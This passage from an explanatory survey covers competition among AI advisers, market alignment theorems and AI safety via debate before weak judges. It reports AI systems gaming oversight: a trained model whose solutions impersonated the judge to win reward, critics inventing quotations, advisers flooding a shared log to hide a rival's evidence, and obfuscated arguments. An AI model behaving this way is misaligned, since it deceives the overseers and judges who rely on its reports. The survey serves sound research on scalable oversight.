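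Larger panels of judges also share blind spots. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine models disagreed with the human majority. Kohli calculated that independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. When all nine models agreed with each other, they matched the human majority 91 percent of the time.

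Some studies suggest that at least one system nearly always has the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 percent, but at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Such figures can be too optimistic when models choose from a list of answers, because one of many models may guess correctly without having any evidence to show anyone. Chen asked the same 79 science questions in two formats. With multiple choice, at least one model was right on each question. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on the same 10 questions.

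Programs written by different systems also tend to fail in similar ways. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), AI agents separately wrote many programs to the same specification. The failures were concentrated in a few recurring kinds of bug, though a majority vote among three programs still improved reliability.

Different reviewers can still find different flaws. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models look for 150 errors planted in code, documents and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 43 percent of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by another model raised the share to 57 percent. But two reviews by the strongest of the other models did about equally well, so the improvement may have come from that model's ability rather than from its being different.

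Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that a weaker system may sometimes be worth adding. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of much less accurate open-weight models. In a vote, however, weak judges can reduce accuracy. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised majority accuracy from 90 to 91.5 percent, but the three models from different companies reached 93.3 percent by themselves. A weak system does less harm when it must submit evidence the overseer can check, because she can test a false alarm and then ignore it.

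In these studies, the models answered or reviewed without any reward for proving one another wrong, so they weren't competing in the way the theorems describe. With such a reward, they might search harder and find flaws that all of them had missed. The studies therefore don't show how large the common blind spot would be among competing systems.

An overseer can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as that one number is larger than another and that it is smaller. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. Suppose both models accept the false statement in 10 out of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The overseer can detect those 6 shared errors from the contradictions. In the other 4, both models consistently give the wrong answer,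 which the overseer can't distinguish from agreement on the truth.

In their tests on models' written answers, contradictions revealed between 30 and 78 percent of shared errors, depending on the dataset, after they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. They also trained a detector to find false claims among those that both models accepted. Given a false claim and a true one, it rated the false one more suspicious 82 percent of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only about 65 percent of the time on new kinds. Guessing would achieve 50 percent.

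## Misaligned AI advisers whose interests average out to the user's

A system that can prove a flaw still needs an incentive to do so. In the zero-sum theorems, that incentive exists because one sender gains by revealing whatever another would like to hide. Companies that offer AI advice are rarely pure opponents. Each may want its users to decide well while also wanting something for itself, and users often choose among many options instead of two verdicts. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, first posted in September 2025 and revised in February 2026, Collina and colleagues prove that competition can still protect a user in this situation, even if no company shares her goals, as long as the companies' private interests cancel out on average.

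### What one misaligned adviser leaves the user

A user with only one misaligned adviser may gain little or nothing from its advice. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies an AI system that knows the answers to several yes-or-no questions. The user scores a point for each question she answers correctly. The system scores a point for each question she answers "yes", whether or not "yes" is correct.

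With one question, this is the same as the prosecutor's problem. With several unrelated questions, the system can treat each as a separate trial, and the user's expected score is the same as if she had no adviser. She may gain if the answers are related, because evidence that makes one "yes" plausible can also reveal other answers. But Yachbes and Tardos prove that she never gains more than half the gap between her score without advice and a perfect score.

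This is because her points and the system's total at most 2 when the true answer to a question is "yes" and exactly 1 when it is "no", so the more the system scores, the lower the most she can score. The system can always draw a second set of answers at random from the prior and show her both sets without telling her which is real. Wherever the two sets disagree, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and she says "yes". If each answer is "yes" with probability 0.3, she says "yes" 51 percent of the time. An optimal scheme does at least as well for the system, so she answers at most 1 + 0.3 − 0.51 = 79 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 70 percent without advice.

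In an example with six related questions, advice raises the user's expected score from 3.1 to 3.9. The general limit would allow 4.55, and nobody has yet shown how close to it a user can get.

### Private interests that cancel out

In Collina and colleagues' main example, a doctor consults AI models sponsored by rival drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover, but it also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug.

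Suppose there are two drugs, A and B, and exactly one works for each patient. The doctor's payoff is 1 if she prescribes the drug that works and 0 otherwise. Each company gets the same payoff as the doctor, plus 2 whenever she prescribes its drug. Company A therefore wants her to prescribe A even to patients whom only B would help. But every prescription earns exactly one company the extra 2, so the average of the two companies' payoffs is always the doctor's payoff plus 1.

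This is an exact case of *market alignment*. Write *u*(*a*, *y*) for the user's utility when she takes action *a* in state *y*, and *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) for the utility of provider *i*. The providers satisfy market alignment with error *ε* if there are weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c* such that

|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*

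for every action and every state. In the example, both weights are 1/2, *c* is −1 and *ε* is 0. The user doesn't need to know the weights, and she never has to average anything herself.

The condition can fail if there is an option that no provider favours. Suppose neither drug works for some patients, so the doctor should prescribe nothing. The companies' average payoff now includes an extra 1 for either drug but nothing extra for no treatment. No choice of weights brings the error below 0.5, the worst possible value for a payoff that is always 0 or 1. A cheap generic drug whose maker sponsors no model causes the same problem. A third model could solve it. For example, if an insurer's model gained 2 whenever the doctor prescribed nothing, every option would carry the same extra 2/3 on average. The error is also smaller when the private interests are smaller. If each drug company gained only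 0.2 from selling its own drug, the error without the insurer would be at most 0.05.

### Why the average protects the user

In the model, the providers simultaneously commit to conversation rules, which fix how their systems will respond. The user observes the rules, questions each system separately over a limited number of rounds, and then takes the action that is best for her given what she has learned. The systems all have the same information, and the user may also have some of her own, such as a patient's history.

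Let *V* be the utility she would get from a single, perfectly aligned system with that information. Blind spots that all the systems share lower *V*, because an aligned system would have them too. The theorem therefore guarantees her the best use of the systems' information, but that information may not reveal the truth.

In the drug example, suppose drug A works for 40 percent of patients and drug B for the other 60 percent. The table compares three outcomes.

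| What the doctor learns | Right prescriptions | Company A's payoff | Company B's payoff | Average payoff minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so she always prescribes B | 60% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Company A's favourite evidence, so she prescribes A to 80% of patients | 60% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Everything | 100% | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The average in the last column always equals the doctor's own payoff. If she is doing worse than she would if she knew everything, the average is lower too, so at least one company would gain by telling her everything. That company is A when she knows nothing and B when she sees A's favourite evidence. Once she knows everything, neither company can take the information back.

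The general proof follows the same steps. Take any equilibrium, and suppose one provider switches to the rule that a perfectly aligned system would use. The user could ignore all the other systems, so she now gets at least *V*. Since this is an equilibrium, the provider that switched can't have gained:

*U*ᵢ after switching ≤ *U*ᵢ in equilibrium (on average, for every provider *i*).

Now multiply each provider's inequality by its weight and add them up. The weighted average of the providers' utilities after a switch is at most the weighted average in equilibrium. By market alignment, the first average is at least *V* − *c* − *ε*, and the second is at most the user's equilibrium utility minus *c* plus *ε*. The constant cancels, which leaves

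user's utility in equilibrium ≥ *V* − 2*ε*.

Adding up the inequalities works only if the switch leads to the same outcome whichever provider makes it. Otherwise each provider would be turning down a different outcome, and we could not use the average to draw conclusions about any one outcome. The outcomes are the same if the ideal rule lets the user learn her best action, because she then takes that action whichever provider she learned it from. A system can achieve this by disclosing all its information, if its messages can hold that much.

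The theorem covers every equilibrium, so the user is safe even if the providers settle on the one she likes least. But it requires the providers to respond to one another. Collina and colleagues show this with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a defence attorney who wants acquittals. Each values the preferred verdict more when it is correct, so their payoffs add up to the judge's. Out of 90 defendants, 60 are guilty. The judge would convict everyone if she had no evidence, so a prosecutor who thinks he is the only sender reveals nothing. A defence attorney who thinks the same runs a test that clears all 30 innocent defendants and 30 of the guilty, which is just accurate enough for the judge to acquit all 60. She then gets 60 of the 90 verdicts right, the same number as if she had convicted everyone. A prosecutor who took the defence's test into account would add evidence of his own,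 since even revealing the whole truth would double his payoff. Consulting several models with different biases may therefore help little if their developers designed each one as though users would consult no other.

### Purely opposed senders

Market alignment is sufficient for a good decision but not necessary. A prosecutor who cares only about convictions and a defence attorney who cares only about acquittals don't satisfy it. Their payoffs average to a constant if weighted equally, and otherwise the average depends on the verdict but not on whether it is correct. If the judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the alignment error is 0.5 and the guarantee falls to zero. Yet the zero-sum theorems show that she learns the truth from these two senders.

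The theorem applies to the attorneys if they share a small interest in the correct verdict. If each also gets 0.1 when the verdict is right, their opposing payoffs from convictions cancel when added, and the sum is 0.2 times the judge's payoff. Giving each attorney a weight of 5 then makes the weighted sum equal the judge's payoff. These weights are allowed because this theorem doesn't require them to add up to 1.

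Large weights also magnify anything else the senders have in common. Suppose the judge can order a retrial, and each attorney earns an extra 0.02 in fees if she does. With weights of 5, this becomes 0.2. The error is then 0.1, and the judge may lose up to 0.2. The possible loss depends on the ratio of the senders' shared private interest to their shared interest in serving the user, which here is one fifth. Ravindran and Cui's robustness result shows that a sufficiently small common interest does little harm, while this bound quantifies the harm.

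A common interest in accuracy also helps where the zero-sum theorems fail. For example, two senders may both stay silent if one gains and the other loses in proportion to the receiver's stated probability. Suppose each also loses 0.1 times the receiver's squared error. With a prior of 0.3, either sender now gains 0.021 on average by revealing the truth, so silence is no longer an equilibrium. As with nearly linear payoffs, though, silence becomes an equilibrium again if investigating reduces a sender's payoff by more than this gain.

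Ravindran and Cui's theorem guarantees that the user learns the exact state, whereas Collina and colleagues guarantee only a good decision, so they don't need the nonlinearity condition. Under their weaker guarantee, a doctor may never learn which of two diseases her patient has if both call for the same drug.

### Users who choose imperfectly

The first theorem requires that an aligned system could teach the user exactly which action is best for her. Almost teaching her this may not be enough, because a user who always takes the action that looks best may switch actions after a tiny change in her beliefs. Two systems that gave her almost the same information could then lead to very different outcomes.

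Collina and colleagues avoid this by having the user choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(*λ* × its estimated utility), a rule that economists call *quantal response*. A high *λ* means that she nearly always picks the action that looks best. A fallible person may choose this way naturally, and a rational one may do so deliberately to get better advice. The user also tells each system her honest estimates in every round.

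She loses at most ln(number of actions) ÷ *λ* by choosing randomly, but small differences in her estimates then have only small effects. If an ideal rule brings all her estimates within *e* of the correct values, changing which provider adopts it changes the outcome by at most exp(4*λe*) − 1, and the guarantee is lower by this amount. The table shows the trade-off for two actions when *e* is 0.001.

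| *λ* | Chance of picking the better action when it is better by 0.1 | Maximum loss from random choice | Maximum loss from sensitivity to estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 0.139 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.035 | 0.083 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 0.007 | 0.492 |

Of these three users, the one in the middle has the best guarantee, while the sharpest chooser has the worst.

To show that conversation can make the estimates accurate, the paper assumes that the user's information and the systems' information are *substitutes*, meaning roughly that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. Exchanging honest estimates then brings the user's estimates close to the correct values, but the proven rate is extremely slow. With two actions, the formula gives about 600 trillion rounds to bring the error within 0.1 in 99 percent of cases. That is a worst-case figure, and a system that could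 send all its information in one message would need only one round. The result is more useful as evidence that the guarantee degrades gradually than as a guide to how long a real conversation should last.

### Picking one adviser

The remaining version of the theorem needs no assumption about how well an aligned system could inform the user. She evaluates all the systems and then uses only the one that gives her the highest expected utility, as a company might after a trial period. She again gets at least *V* − 2*ε* in every equilibrium.

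Suppose she were getting less. Any provider that switched to the ideal rule would become her choice, and she would listen to nobody else, so the outcome would be the same whichever provider switched. The inequalities can therefore be added up as before. Providers she doesn't choose still care what she does, so one of them would switch. A drug company, for example, may want her to learn the truth from its model rather than rely on a rival's biased one.

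She no longer has to combine evidence from many sources, but she must measure how useful each system is. Precise measurement was hard for the overseer who tried a system on 60 flawed programs.

Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020) had already found, in *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, that a receiver can get all the information she needs by picking one sender. They made a different assumption, that no sender can rule out that a rival shares the receiver's preferences. Suppose a policy is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and a policymaker can consult two experts. Each expert independently has a 10 percent chance of sharing her aims and otherwise wants the policy adopted whether or not it is beneficial. Both experts commit to a way of advising before they learn whether the policy is beneficial and whether they share her aims.

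If there were only one expert, he would recommend the policy unless he shared her aims and knew it was harmful, so she would decide correctly 55 percent of the time. If she hears both, there is an equilibrium in which each behaves this way and she decides correctly 59.5 percent of the time. But if she compares their commitments and then listens to only one, she decides correctly every time, in every equilibrium.

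This happens because the experts undercut each other. Suppose she is about to choose an expert who sometimes misleads her. His rival can offer the same advice, except that he tells her the truth in some of the cases where he shares her aims. She prefers this offer, and so does the rival, because he is more honest only when he wants what she wants. The first expert can respond in the same way, so no offer is stable unless it gives her all the information she needs. If the chance of shared aims is exactly zero, neither expert can undercut the other this way, and she may be right only half the time.

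Each theorem covers cases that the other does not. When both experts want the policy, no average of their interests resembles the policymaker's, so market alignment fails. In the drug example, the companies' interests average out to the doctor's, but each company always prefers its own drug, so Gradwohl and colleagues' assumption fails. For an AI market, their assumption would require a real chance that some developer has aligned its system, while market alignment requires that the developers' systems are misaligned in different directions.

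### Do real models satisfy the condition?

Developers might misalign their systems in different directions by accident. Suppose each tries to give its system the user's utility function, and their errors are independent and average to zero. The average utility function of many systems will then be close to hers. Collina and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient number of systems. With 10 actions and 100 states, 530 systems are enough to bring the error below 0.1 with 95 percent probability. However, models' mistakes are not independent, and adding models doesn't remove a bias they all share.

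Collina and colleagues tested how well combinations of models approximate a user's utility. They prompted GPT-4.1 mini to judge 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset as an everyday person with common sense, and treated its scores as the user's utility. Another model rephrased the prompt 100 times, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the same scenarios under each version. These 100 sets of scores represented 100 imperfectly aligned systems. In a second test, the user's utility was the average human rating of each film in the MovieLens dataset, and the systems were simulated with 100 variants of a prompt to rate films as an average viewer.

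The table shows how much a weighted combination of all 100 variants reduced the mean squared error compared with the best single variant. The researchers chose the best weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest.

| Dataset | Weights that add up to 1 | Any non-negative weights | Variants with a non-zero weight (any weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 52% | 52% | about 18 |
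| MovieLens | 71% | 75% | about 26 |

A simple average did much worse, and on MovieLens it was less accurate than the best single variant. Averaging 100 variants should have removed most of the error if their errors were independent, so the result suggests the variants shared a bias. The weighted combinations succeeded by relying on the minority of variants whose errors offset one another. Results were similar when the prompts described distinct characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

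A third test used OpinionQA, a set of survey questions with answers from real people and nine language models. For 50 randomly chosen respondents on each of several topics, weighted combinations of the models matched a person's answers better than the best single model did.

These tests support the idea that a group of models can contain a better approximation of a user than any single member does. They don't establish that the theorem's condition holds in a real market. The theorem requires a small error for every action in every state, and a combination that is nearly right on 999 scenarios can be badly wrong on the thousandth. In addition, the variants in the first two tests were all one model given different instructions. Rival companies may differ more, which would help, but they may also share commercial interests that rephrasing a prompt would not reveal. For example, if every provider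 gains when users spend longer talking to its system, no set of weights cancels out that shared interest.

### Simulated competition

Collina and colleagues also simulated the game in which the user picks one system. They used three small tables of utilities, two invented and one based on MovieLens ratings, with five or six providers each. Every provider starts with the policy it would choose if it had no rivals, and the user picks the policy that is best for her. The other providers then take turns looking for a policy that both they and the user would prefer to the current choice. The process stops when no provider can find one.

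In the simulations, the user's utility never fell below the theorem's bound, which had to be true if the calculations were correct. The worst equilibrium gave her exactly the guaranteed amount in some cases and more in most. For about a quarter of the groups of providers drawn from the MovieLens table, she did better when the providers took turns than in the worst equilibrium. Much of the benefit came from adding a second provider, which raised her utility significantly in most cases.

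None of these experiments tested a deployed model trying to persuade a person. The simulated user knows exactly what each policy would do for her and never misreads the evidence. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylised and acknowledge that it assumes providers will find an equilibrium that is hard even to compute. They add that the commitment assumption may become less accurate as AI agents carry more memory between sessions.

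Competition may have the opposite effect when the people being advised judge less well. *Moloch's Bargain* (El, 2025) studied language models that compete for audiences and found that market pressure can systematically erode their alignment. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes a user who rewards only what improves her decisions, whereas an audience may reward whatever wins it over. The finding suggests that the theorem's guarantee depends heavily on users' ability to distinguish advice that improves their decisions from advice that is merely persuasive.

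### Many users with different goals

Real providers serve many users who want different things. In a follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether competition can protect all these users at once. The answer depends on whether a provider can treat users differently. A chatbot with accounts and memory can, while a model whose weights anyone can download behaves the same way for everybody.

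Suppose two users can each pick one of 11 options, which are equally likely to be right, or abstain. A user gets 1 for the right option, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for abstaining, so without information she abstains. Two providers know the answer. Provider 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 picks correctly and 2/3 if user 2 abstains. Provider 2 has the same payoffs with the two users swapped.

| | User 1 gets | User 2 gets | Each provider gets |
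|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody learns the answer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2/3 |
| Both users learn the answer | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

If each provider must offer everyone the same model, telling one user the answer means telling both. Neither provider wants to do that, so both providers staying silent is an equilibrium. With personalised models, provider 1 can tell user 1 alone and raise its payoff from 2/3 to 1. Provider 2 can do the same for user 2. Both users then learn the answer, and both providers are worse off than if they had stayed silent.

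The general theorem for personalised models assumes that each provider's utility is approximately a sum of separate parts, one for each user's action. It also assumes that, for each user, a weighted combination of the providers' parts for her action is close to her own utility. Every user then does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with a perfectly aligned system. The providers may now have different information, so the aligned system used for comparison has only the information they all share. The proof applies the earlier argument to each user separately, since a provider can improve its advice to one user without changing its advice to anyone else.

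Only some of the providers need to satisfy these conditions. A new user with unusual goals can't spoil the guarantee for existing users, though one could if everyone shared a single model. In one example, a provider tells its only user the truth, which gives her a payoff of 1. When a second user arrives whom the provider would like to keep uninformed, it stops informing either of them, and the first user's payoff falls to 2/3.

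A uniform model can still serve everyone if each provider's utility is approximately a weighted sum of the users' utilities and each provider can reveal all it knows. This requirement is stronger because it rules out a provider having any substantial interest that its users don't share. A provider can also recover much of the benefit of personalisation if its model starts each conversation by asking who the user is. Users have no reason to lie, since the honest answer gets them the conversation that suits them best.

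Collina and colleagues checked both conditions on OpinionQA, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Adding models improved the fit for both conditions, though some groups remained harder to match, and very conservative respondents were the hardest of the political groups. Errors were 30 to 40 percent larger for the stronger condition. The guarantee for uniform models also multiplies the error by a factor that is large when every provider gives some group little weight. With one provider, this factor ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000, depending on the model, and it fell steeply with two or three. Even a factor of 7 would turn an error of 0.05 into a possible loss of 2 × 0.05 × 7 = 0.7, when a user can get at most 1.

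Personalisation therefore gives the better guarantee, but it makes the user's task harder. She has to judge the version of each model that she would get, and she may learn little about it from other people's experience.

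## AI debates before weaker judges

A user who compares several AI systems needs good judgement, and the theorems assume that hers is perfect. She applies Bayes' rule without error and takes in everything the senders submit without effort. Gentzkow and Kamenica say their main results require these assumptions. Real judges, whether people or AI models, get tired, skim, and sometimes mistake a long case for a strong one.

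### When the receiver can't read everything

In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, a sender can't remove information that the others reveal, but only because the receiver reads everything. If her time is limited, a sender can keep her from seeing a rival's evidence by adding more material than she can read.

The overseer from the earlier example must decide whether to deploy code. Out of every 100 programs, 60 are safe, and she deploys a program only if she is at least 90 percent sure it is safe. Suppose the AI systems write their test results to one shared log. When a program is flawed, system C adds a single entry that shows it failing. All the other entries are passes, and she can't tell a pass from a failure without reading the entry. She has time to read 100 entries, which she picks at random.

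| Entries in the log | Chance of finding the failure in a flawed program | Belief in safety if she finds no failure | Programs deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 1 | 60, all safe |
| 120 | 83% | 0.9 | 67, of which 7 are flawed |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.63 | 0 |

System A, whose goal is deployment, only has to add 20 useless entries to a log of 100. It then gets the same 67 deployments it would get as the only sender, even though C has submitted proof of every flaw.

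C can do better still, because it wants the overseer to reject the code. If it pads the log to 1,000 entries, it hides its own proof, but she can no longer trust a clean sample, so she rejects everything. A can't shorten the log, so C gets the outcome it would have chosen without rivals. The overseer knows exactly how the log was made and draws the right conclusion from what she reads. Her only limitation is time, but that is enough to undo the benefit of competition. She could protect herself by letting each system submit its own short report.

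### How hard it is to find the best reply

Senders can also find it very hard to compute their best replies. Hossain and colleagues, who used neural networks to search for stable combinations of experiments, proved that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for solving it would also provide fast methods for a huge class of problems that have no known ones. The problem is NP-hard even with only two senders, if there are many states and actions, and accepting a reply very slightly short of the best doesn't make it easier.

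Independent experiments make the sender's problem hard because each result a rival might produce leaves the receiver with a different belief, and the sender must find one experiment that works well across all of those beliefs. Hossain and colleagues show that this can be as hard as designing a single public announcement to persuade many listeners who want different things. A lone sender faces only one starting belief and can find his best experiment efficiently.

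Finding an equilibrium is easy if the receiver has a single best action in each state, because the senders can together reveal the state, even if each has only a few possible messages. Suppose the states are numbered 00 to 99 and each of three senders can report only one digit. The first reports the first digit, the second reports the second digit, and the third reports the last digit of the sum of the two digits. Any two of these reports identify the state, so no sender can hide it by changing his report.

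Hossain and colleagues prove that if the receiver is indifferent between actions in some states, finding an equilibrium can be about as hard as finding one in an arbitrary two-player game. Their proof is for two senders, two states and four actions, with many possible messages and certain rules for breaking ties. Computer scientists know no fast general method for either problem.

These worst-case results don't overturn the theorem about zero-sum senders. Its proof only requires a sender to find a reply that improves on what he is doing, even if it isn't the best one, and near-conclusive evidence is a simple reply that works. But he has to know how strong his rival's weakest evidence is. Otherwise, he may fail to find the improvement, and the receiver may remain uncertain.

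### Debate between AI systems

Debate is the closest researchers have come to testing these ideas on AI. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI model decides which is right. The reward is zero-sum, so one system gains what the other loses. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, which would let a judge supervise systems that know more than the judge does.

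The debaters have the same incentives as two opposed attorneys, but their evidence is harder to judge than the evidence in persuasion theory, where the receiver knows how much weight to give each piece. A debater can invent a quotation or misdescribe a calculation, and the judge may not know how often debaters do this. Debaters also reply to one another over several rounds, whereas the senders in most of the theorems choose their experiments once and simultaneously.

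Debate can work only by leading the judge to something she can check. If she could check nothing, it would be as useless to her as the unsupported claims of two opposing attorneys.

Suppose a debater claims that 1,024 invoices add up to £500,000, when the true total is £510,000. The judge has time to check one invoice. The opponent asks for the totals of the first and second halves. These have to add up to £500,000, so at least one of them is false. The opponent picks a false one and asks the debater to split it again. After ten splits, they reach a single invoice whose amount the debater has misstated, and the judge looks it up. If the original total had been correct, the debater could have given the true amount at each step, and the opponent would have ended up challenging a correct amount. The judge reaches the right verdict in both cases after checking one invoice.

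The opponent in this example knows every invoice. In harder problems, an honest debater might need far more computing power to defend the truth than a dishonest one needs to attack it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) addresses this problem. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the computation an honest debater needs grows only moderately with the size of the problem, and a dishonest debater gains nothing from having exponentially more.

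Another difficulty is the *obfuscated argument*. Suppose a debater argues for a false conclusion in 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the bad step. If he guesses, he will almost certainly point to a sound step, and the judge will check it and side with the first debater. In the *prover-estimator debate* that Brown-Cohen and his co-authors proposed in 2025, the opponent estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true, so he doesn't have to find the flaw. This method is guaranteed to work only for arguments whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in these estimates. That would exclude a chain of 1,000 independent steps that must all hold, because the conclusion is certain if each step is certain but only 37 percent likely if each step is 99.9 percent likely.

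These protocols give the judge a small task, but she still has to do it properly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showing that a dishonest debater may win if the judge makes systematic errors. Juries whose members make different errors may reduce the risk.

### Does debate help people judge?

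Experimenters usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI adviser argues for an assigned answer. That answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right 50 percent of the time. This makes consultancy easy to beat. A judge's accuracy before she hears any argument is a more demanding comparison.

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models argue about a text that the judge could not see. Debate helped weaker judges, and it helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. But according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges in that study who heard only one adviser agreed with it more often when it was more skilled, and so became less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive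 Proof* (2026) reports that in similar experiments with people, many errors occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge can see the whole problem. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy in these tasks, and it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. This fits the theory of persuasion fairly well, because a debater can give the judge new evidence by quoting a text she can't see, but can only help her reason about a problem she already sees in full.

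Two later studies measured people's accuracy before and after they heard the arguments. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease after questioning either one copy of GPT-4o or two copies that argued opposite sides. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total, on scientific and technological topics that few non-experts know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each other, and each wrote three short arguments.

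| Experiment | AI advisers | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | One | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Two, opposed | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | One | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two, opposed | 41.3% | 57.6% |

In both studies, people became more accurate with two opposed advisers but not with one. They were still wrong in 30 to 42 percent of cases, however, whereas the theorems predict that zero-sum senders will reveal the truth. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people were only slightly more accurate after debate than if they had tossed a coin. Their accuracy started below 50 percent, partly because the researchers had balanced the groups so that about half held a false general belief about the topic.

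Combining several people's judgements after a debate helped more. When Carro and colleagues weighted each person's vote by their confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

### When AI models are the judges

A company that trains AI systems on millions of examples can't have a person judge each one, so it would need AI judges. Carro and colleagues found that reading debates made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Accuracy fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, and from 85.3 to 79.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, although Claude's change was not statistically significant.

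Elasky and colleagues studied what makes debate succeed or fail. In their experiments, a stronger model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its answer. In the debate version, a second copy of that model also said whether it agreed and argued for its view. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The single-adviser version was a fairer comparison with debate than ordinary consultancy, in which the adviser can be made to defend an answer it didn't produce.

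They tried five pairs of models. In three, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came because the judge rejected wrong answers it would otherwise have accepted. In the other two, the critic made no measurable difference.

In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the answer much less often once a critic had spoken, treating the criticism as one more opinion to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is what we would expect if debate works by pointing the judge to something verifiable.

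In these experiments, one independent critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. This is closer to the persuasion model, in which each sender submits evidence once, than to the long exchanges that debate theory describes.

Adding more AI judges didn't reliably help either. Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read debates and then discuss them. Judges in the minority abandoned right answers 25.8 percent of the time but corrected wrong ones 17.7 percent of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models.

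### Training systems to win

In most of these experiments, the researchers told existing models which side to argue, or asked them to state and defend their own view. Models trained to be truthful may not argue hard for a false answer. Carro and colleagues had to instruct their debaters to argue consistently, because otherwise both might have drifted towards the same position. The theorems are about senders who choose whatever serves them best, so training debaters to win is a better test of them.

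In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution, and the model was rewarded if the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was whatever the solver lost.

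Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge. Partway through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model kept its accuracy.

| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
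| Judge sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| No judge, reward for the correct answer | 77.3% |

The gain in peak accuracy is small, about 45 percent of the gap between the judge-only method and training on correct answers. Accuracy that lasts as training continues matters more in practice, because a developer who lacks the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

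The critic didn't become honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for the solver's defeat, and late in training it rarely conceded. It pointed out real gaps but also quibbled over the wording of problems. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver answer the critique partly compensated for the weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which accuracy improved but critics increasingly won with spurious objections.

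Another of the DeepMind experiments casts doubt on the assumption that a sender who knows the truth and gains from revealing it can persuade the judge. The researchers used correct answers to train the critic in two ways. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy.

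### Do opposed persuaders cancel each other out?

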